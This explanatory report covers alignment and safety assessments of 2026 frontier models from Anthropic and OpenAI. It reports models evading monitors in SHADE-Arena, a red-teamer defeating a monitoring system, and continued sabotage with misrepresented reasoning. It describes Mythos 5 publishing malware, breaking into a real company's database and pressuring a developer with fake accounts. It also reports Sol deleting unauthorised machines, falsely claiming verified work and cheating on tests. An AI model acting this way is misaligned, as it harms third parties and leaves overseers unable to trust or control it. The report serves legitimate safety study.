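The first step is weaker than it was for previous releases. Earlier models had shown no signs of hidden goals in heavy use, but Anthropic gives that record less weight because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability. The second step has an exception, which is the model's tendency to work around obstacles. Anthropic thinks it is possible but unlikely that an extreme case of this could accidentally cause serious harm. For example, the model might get past a security restriction and leave a permanent weakness behind.

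For the third step, Anthropic tested how well the model could hide things. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 4–5% of cases when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic also encouraged it to be selective about when to attempt the secret task. With the most effective prompt, it attempted only one of the tasks, and about 35% of those attempts succeeded unnoticed. In another test, the model had to keep a password secret from a persistent questioner. No recent model could do this reliably over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

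A model could also escape detection by misbehaving so rarely that a test of a few thousand sessions would probably miss it. Anthropic checked for this ability by asking Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Over 4,000 trials, it never took the action unless the prompt supplied a random code or a method for making random choices.

These results make reliable concealment less plausible. However, the secret tasks differ from the actions that worry Anthropic, and the secret appears in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep. Anthropic also cannot rule out that the model did badly on purpose, though it considers this unlikely.

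The fourth step also depends on the model not knowing the monitoring system's weaknesses. A staff member of METR, the nonprofit that had earlier tested GPT-5, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. Most attacks failed against the current monitor, but the best strategy reduced the detection rate to about zero. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview does not know about such weaknesses and would be unlikely to find them without feedback.

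Limited ability is only temporarily reassuring, because a more capable model with the same propensities as Mythos Preview could undermine the last two steps. Anthropic writes that it would probably give such a model a higher risk rating and that precautions have to improve faster to keep risk low.

### Would the assessment have caught a misaligned model?

In the update, Anthropic argues that its assessment would probably have detected it if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned, meaning that it pursued a harmful goal consistently across situations. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned, addressed this claim, which it calls the "reliability of the assessment".

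A clean result is only as informative as the assessment is reliable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is coherently misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If the assessment catches 80% of misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a pass reduces the chance to about 4%, which is hardly any reassurance. (All these numbers are invented.)

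Redwood also thinks current assessments are not critical, because models as capable as Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On that view, most of the reassurance comes from the estimate of risk made before any testing. That estimate will be less reassuring for more capable models, so the reliability of the assessment will matter more.

Anthropic has tested the reliability of its methods directly in four exercises, training or instructing models to be misaligned and then checking whether the methods would expose them. The methods found misalignment in the first three exercises, although in one of them the automated audit identified the problem in only seven of ten models. In the most recent exercise, the audit completely missed a model trained to put bugs into code only after the model had used the same memory file across several sessions.

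The missed model's bad behaviour depended on a particular trigger, so the model was not coherently misaligned. Anthropic also reports that its monitors catch the behaviour when it occurs, and that the trigger does not arise in the company's current use of its models. The failure is therefore better evidence about narrow, hidden flaws than about Redwood's question.

The successes are also weak evidence on that question. Anthropic made an extensive effort to hide the misaligned trait in only one of the major exercises, which used a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5. A capable model that was coherently misaligned might make such an effort itself. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that a misaligned model would pass every test if it settled on relatively simple strategies during training. He still accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview itself.

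### Better behaviour or better concealment

mkatavic, a forum user, raised a related objection to how Anthropic reads its scores. A lower misbehaviour rate could mean that a model is better aligned, or that it is better at hiding its misalignment. When the more capable model has the better score, mkatavic sees no good reason to be confident in the first explanation.

Anthropic discusses this possibility in the update. Besides the tests of limited ability, it points to its staff's use of the model, where the tasks are real and there is no test to recognise. But everyday work may not include the extreme situations that would reveal a hidden goal. To cover those, Anthropic repeated part of its audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition, as it had with Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking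 changed little. Anthropic did not apply this method to its most realistic audit sessions.

The company also says it does not train models directly against its audits or monitors, which would risk teaching them to hide misbehaviour. But in about 8% of the episodes in one phase of training, a technical error let the software that assigned rewards see the model's private reasoning. This could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out, and Anthropic does not know whether it did. The error also affected Opus 4.6, so it does not clearly explain the difference between the two models' scores.

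The system card describes a capability test in which the final version of Mythos Preview had to make predictions from a set of data. The model used administrator access to find the correct answers, reasoned that a nearly perfect result would look suspicious, and submitted a less accurate solution that still relied on cheating. Its willingness to conceal what it had done qualifies Anthropic's statement that it had not seen the final version attempt the kinds of deception found earlier. But the model also wrote its plan down where a researcher could read it.

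mkatavic would find the scores more convincing if each generation of models came with new alignment tests that had no direct link to the old ones, and if developers also ran them on older models. Anthropic partly did this with its new test of reckless action, which it ran on several earlier models too. Mythos Preview's low rate there is good evidence that it had become less reckless. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because a model with such a goal might have no reason to be careless with someone's files.

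### The outside sabotage test

The UK AI Security Institute tested two pre-release versions of Mythos Preview for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. In the main test, the model worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to undermine the work. Anthropic reports that the model never did so and almost never refused to help with safety research.

In a second test, the model received a record in which it appeared to have already started sabotaging a project, and testers checked whether it would continue. The earlier version actively continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output misrepresented its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

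Multiplying these figures gives a rough covert sabotage rate of about 8% of all trials for the earlier version of Mythos Preview and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure must come from very few cases, so the exact ratio means little, but the main alignment scores would lead one to expect Mythos Preview to have the lower rate.

Anthropic said it was disappointed but considered this a fairly narrow weakness. The testers had supplied the first steps of the sabotage, and Mythos Preview never took such steps on its own in the main test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili are less reassured, because an attacker could deliberately give the model such material and a careless user could do so by accident.

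The clean result in the main test also has limits. When testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real use from reconstructed tasks, it was right 78% of the time, and it could have recognised the sabotage tests without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute says it cannot rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. The tests also covered only a few scenarios, and would probably miss a model that sabotaged research extremely rarely or only when it was confident that nobody would notice.

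## Claude Mythos 5: a good audit result and an attack on real systems

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is available to everyone and passes most hacking and biology requests to an older model. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners and has some of those safeguards lifted.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour in the automated audit, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. The system card placed the model slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview. A reader of these results alone would have expected a more capable model that behaved about as well as its predecessors.

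During a hacking test, however, Mythos 5 published malicious software on the open internet and used leaked login details to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the systems it was attacking as simulated.

### How the model reached real systems

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. The test machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

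Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to open the account it needed, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed online for less than an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

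The model first considered that the internet might be real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) quotes its early reasoning that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the security scanners ran its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

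Anthropic discovered the attack in a review it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Effect on real systems | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
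| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

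### Before or after the system card

The attack probably came before the system card. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed when the Mythos 5 run took place. But Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April and says that all of them occurred in tests it regularly runs before a release. It released Mythos 5 on 9 June and did not find the attack until 24 July.

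If the run did come first, Anthropic already had a record of the behaviour when it described the model's misalignment as low, but nobody had read it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Hacking tests and alignment tests also had separate purposes, so a hacking test could produce evidence about alignment that never reached the alignment score.

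### Two accounts of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they arguably had good reason to think everything they found was simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of those involved, stopped when it realised its target was real.

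By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its view. It found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also said it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% in the original run. Bias does not explain all of that gap. The original model, unlike the copies, had instructions that falsely ruled out internet access, and anyone who trusted them would have discounted signs of a real network.

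But the false instructions cannot explain how the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. When it published the package more than a thousand steps later, the figure was close to zero, although the model had seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

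The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, one tool detected a signal that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive.

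### Would a correct belief have stopped it?

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, stronger evidence that it was real should have made the model attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changing what it sees and checking what it does next.

Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This is Anthropic's main evidence of recklessness, though the model's belief may have changed less than those figures suggest. Anthropic also pooled reruns from two points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems.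 The model said they might in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it. A model that thinks the target might be real but expects no consequences is careless, which is different from knowingly attacking real people or systems.

An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also worked, but the effect faded quickly:

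| Model's own turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue what it was doing, which may also have affected how it interpreted new evidence. The same pattern appeared in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

Those models did respond to other cues. Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that it had permission. It already thought its target was a real company, so further evidence of this made no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of reruns of the unchanged transcript and 67% of reruns with the extra evidence. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

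The internal model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it going.

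### Why the audit gave no warning

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its automated audit had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, so that situation had a weight of zero in the scoring formula.

The company had seen milder versions of both problems. Mythos Preview had behaved more ruthlessly than its predecessors in Andon Labs' business simulation. In a business evaluation, Fable 5 called price fixing unethical, then justified doing it by arguing that the rule did not apply. An auditor who took this reasoning as a sign of a general habit might have looked for it in hacking tests, where it could do more damage.

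A decision during training may also have contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave one version tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and the company worried that the impossible tasks had made the first one lazy.

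The released version had scored slightly worse on alignment tests but was still comparable to Mythos Preview, and the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. It later resumed training from a midpoint with a wider set of such exercises and compared the result with the released model on scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning. The model with more exercises averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

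### The replication tests

After the incidents, Anthropic used its auditing software to simulate them and ran several models through each simulation. In the capture-the-flag simulation, a model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted systems. A grader counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system.

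In a second test, the model worked on ordinary tasks in software, data engineering and system administration that it could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The test counted attempts as well as successes.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
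| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the text and caption for the sandbox test, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Anthropic may be comparing Mythos 5 only with its most capable recent models, but it also writes that Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model in all the replications. In the charted results, Mythos 5 is an extreme outlier only in the capture-the-flag test, and it is close to Opus 4.6 in the sandbox test.

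These results differ from the audit's ranking. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in the audit, but did severe harm about twice as often in the capture-the-flag test. Sonnet 5's system card, also from June, describes it as less aligned than Anthropic's larger models. Yet it did better than both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in each replication, and its 12% rate in the capture-the-flag test was the lowest of any model. Opus 5, which Anthropic called its most aligned model in July, came fifth of eight in that test, although its result is too close to those of Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 to rank the three reliably.

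Giving the capture-the-flag scenario a small weight in the audit would have separated the models' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both misbehave in 2% of sessions in an audit that omits the scenario. If the developer then gives the scenario 1% of the total weight, Mythos 5's score becomes 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 82% = 2.8%, and Opus 4.8's becomes 2.4%.

The new ranking doesn't measure alignment in general either, because the order of the models changes between the three original transcripts, even though all three come from similar hacking exercises. Anthropic also placed each model at the decisive moments of these transcripts and checked whether it would take the next step. Opus 5 held back every time in Mythos 5's transcript, about half the time in Opus 4.7's and almost never in the internal model's. The much older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85%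 of the time in the internal model's transcript.

Anthropic modelled the capture-the-flag scenario on cases in which Mythos 5 had already behaved badly, which tends to make that model look worse than a randomly chosen scenario would. The same selection effect appears in the replayed transcripts, where the models involved did particularly badly at decision points from their own transcripts.

### Evidence from the open internet

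A separate incident makes it unlikely that selection explains everything. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. It ran the test 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and acted beyond the test's scope in nine of them, or 21%. The same happened in one of the other 79 runs, or about 1%. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, unlike at Irregular, where the setup was faulty. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos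 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The numbers are small, and runs of a single challenge are not independent samples of a model's general behaviour. But two organisations using different environments both found this model unusually aggressive. This suggests that it is more prone to aggression than other models, which the June audit had missed.

### Why Mythos 5 stood out

The gap in the audit explains why Anthropic had no warning, but not why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models in the same situation. The obvious possible explanations are its greater skill, flaws in its training, and its belief that the situation was not real.

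Mythos 5 was more skilled than earlier models. Before its release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview, by a margin that looked roughly in line with the existing trend. Mythos 5 had to keep working for many hours before it could publish anything, so its skill may have helped it get past obstacles that would have stopped a weaker model. In the formula r = q × p, greater skill of this kind would raise *q*, the share of sessions in which the model is able to misbehave.

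But the incidents mostly involved basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company. Although greater capability made the damage possible, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable model in its comparison, did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic suspects that training that rewarded cheating was the main reason for the differences in the sandbox test. In April, it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. It later trained an Opus 4.8 variant on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did.

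This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in Mythos 5, which also had a rate of zero in that simulation. Anthropic searched the training records but did not settle the question. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% over Mythos 5's training. In some computer-use exercises, the model excused risky or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. It did this in 0.65% of episodes early in training, far more than other models, but in only 0.14% by the end, compared with 0.21% for Opus 5. Opus 5 still behaved much better in the capture-the-flag test.

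The missing exercises in accepting failure are a better-supported cause, because Anthropic compared versions of the same model. But that comparison measured biased reasoning, not harmful actions. Older models such as Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning but did much less harm in the capture-the-flag test, so more biased reasoning does not always mean more harm. Some other trait, perhaps persistence, must have made this common failing unusually dangerous in Mythos 5.

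The remaining explanation is that the models in the replications correctly recognised a simulation and saw no harm in attacking it. In every severely harmful run, the model said it believed something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but treated the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors.

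A formula helps to show what follows. Let *b* be the share of runs in which a model decides that its targets are fake, *p*_f its rate of severe harm in those runs and *p*_r its rate in the rest. Then

r = b × p_f + (1 − b) × p_r

In the replication, *p*_r was zero, so *r* = *b* × *p*_f. Since *p*_f cannot exceed 100%, Mythos 5 must have decided that its targets were fake in at least 82% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that the situation was fake, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude this.

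The worry with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 was that recognising a test made them behave better than they would in real use. Here, recognising a simulation was associated with worse behaviour, so the replication may overstate the danger. Anthropic warns against treating its rates as estimates for real use, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside tests.

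However, the original attack can't be excused on the grounds that the model's belief was correct, because the internet was real. A *p*_r of zero is also not very reassuring if a model can persuade itself of the belief that permits the harm. The resampling experiments suggest that Mythos 5 did something like this, and that its wish to continue shaped its belief. If so, better evidence that the environment was real would help only when it left no room for another interpretation.

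XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models seem to behave better: because their training improved or because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic's case for training is stronger for biased reasoning than for harmful actions overall, because it compared two differently trained versions of Mythos 5 on the same scenarios.

### The risk rating after Mythos 5

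Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, two of the four ratings went up, and neither rose above "low".

The report describes the situation as of 15 July, before Anthropic had found the incidents. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating, which suggests that the company had become less confident more than that it had discovered a new danger. It had already signalled in April that more capable models might need a higher rating.

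The incidents have limited relevance to that rating, which mainly concerns actions that could make a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says that Fable 5's safeguards against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

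The April argument relied partly on monitors to catch most harmful attempts, and the Mythos 5 transcript weakens that part. When Anthropic ran the transcript through the monitor that reviews its models' internal work after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The April argument also relied on the model writing its reasoning down, but a monitor that reads this reasoning can adopt the model's mistakes. A newer system that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

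Outside review of the rating has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the broader access the company has since announced for independent evaluators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review covers AI systems speeding up AI research, so it does not independently confirm the misalignment rating. In September, METR also agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and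 staff for an initial eight weeks, but its findings do not appear to be public yet.

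## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: a worse score, then a better one

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, on 9 July 2026. Sol was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not present it as better aligned. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding work, although it rarely did so. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and called it the company's most aligned model.

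Capability rose with both releases, but alignment results got worse with Sol and then much better with Astra. More capable models therefore don't automatically score better or worse. Astra's improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI measured it mainly against Sol.

### Better in conversation, worse as an agent

Before releasing Sol, OpenAI re-ran past conversations and tasks with it to estimate how it would behave in use. In ChatGPT conversations, Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often.

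In coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at 0.251%, or about one task in 400. An overall ranking of the two models would therefore depend on how conversations and coding tasks were weighted.

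In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, especially at the highest reasoning-effort settings, which let a model think for longer. Persistence also helps an agent finish difficult tasks, so it may have raised both Sol's capability and its rate of misbehaviour. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, it saw an increase in misbehaviour about as large as it had estimated.

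### Cheating and the measurement of capability

Sol's behaviour also made its capability hard to measure. METR (2026) tested it on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

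| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding a loophole. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

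Low capability can hide a model's propensity to misbehave. Sol's high propensity to cheat instead obscured its capability. Testers therefore cannot assume that their measure of either one is unaffected by the other.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It published this in June, more than two months before OpenAI released a model that showed far fewer faults.

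### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test when the company published Sol's card. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, from 8 July, agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym reached the internet, shared findings on an improvised message board and searched outside systems for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, but Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. Both models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's technical report adds that in a separate run on 19 July, another unreleased model used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service.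 That model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI noticed the agents' activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, too late to include the incident in Sol's card.

### Astra's results

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. Astra was also much better at hacking than Sol. In a test of escaping from sandboxes and similar restrictions, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

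OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements on most alignment tests. The first four rows below show results at each model's maximum reasoning effort, except the row on other agents, for which the card does not specify a setting.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
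| Trying to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended harm in workplace tasks, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The planted-shortcut test grew out of the Hugging Face incident. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. For the new test, OpenAI took a set of the hardest tasks and hid a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Getting this flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier tasks.

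Sol attacked the off-limits system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for Sol, and an updated version of the test, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September, gives 59.6%. All three figures for Sol are far above Astra's zero.

OpenAI ran this test without its production safeguards. In its account of the incident, OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. A reduction of that size would lower Sol's score from 55.4% to below 0.6%. The instructions and software around a model can therefore affect its score almost as much as replacing the model.

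### Which tests were new to the model

OpenAI built the blocked-command and warning tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. It developed the shortcut test after the incident and says it did not create training exercises aimed at that test. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the effect would carry over.

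The two tests run after training suggest that it carried over only partly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model called Auto-review can refuse a risky command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. The blocked-command test starts just after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and Astra never tried. In the warning test, the obstacle comes from the work environment, for example as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way around such obstacles in 19% of runs.

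Astra's results on the two tests are very different, though both measure whether a model respects a restriction. An explicit refusal from a safety reviewer may be easier to recognise as a firm boundary than an error message, which in ordinary software work is often a fault to fix. OpenAI notes that the warning test mostly covers low-stakes situations.

The workplace tests use realistic email, browsing, project-management and sales applications. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task. Without further guidance, Sol caused an unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. By default, users get a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must stop and ask for approval. With this policy, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

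The policy reduces Astra's advantage from a factor of 5.5 to 2.7, because it helps Sol much more. The comparison without the policy is more informative about how the models behave by default, while the comparison with it is closer to what a customer would gain by switching from Sol to Astra.

### How deployment simulation works

Unlike these tests, deployment simulation draws its situations from real work. For Astra, the procedure had five steps:

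1. OpenAI collected past Codex tasks from its own staff, keeping those for which it could restore the conversation and the working files.
2. It left each conversation unchanged up to the final turn and had Astra produce that turn, with the scaffold and instructions used in production.
3. When Astra used a tool, another AI model supplied a simulated response. This model could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace to make the response more accurate.
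4. A monitor read the result, including Astra's reasoning, and graded any misbehaviour by type and by severity from 0 to 4.
5. OpenAI repeated the process with Sol on the same tasks and compared the flags.

Severity 3 covers the kind of serious action that Sol took more often than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

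Over 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above (0.135%) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), a reduction of 53%. Neither model received a severity-4 flag. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Astra's serious flags were for the same kind of overreach as Sol's. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. When another user asked for an emergency change, Astra rewrote the safeguard that kept unreviewed code out of production. Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials became more common.

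Comparing rates across cards would exaggerate the improvement. Sol's rate was 0.251% in July and 0.135% in September, although the model was essentially the same. Between the two measurements, OpenAI changed the tasks and expanded the monitor's categories from six to eleven. Astra's rate of 0.063% is roughly half of Sol's September rate, which is the like-for-like comparison, but three quarters lower than Sol's July rate.

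### Did Astra recognise the simulation?

Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This could have made Astra's score misleadingly good, which was also a concern with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

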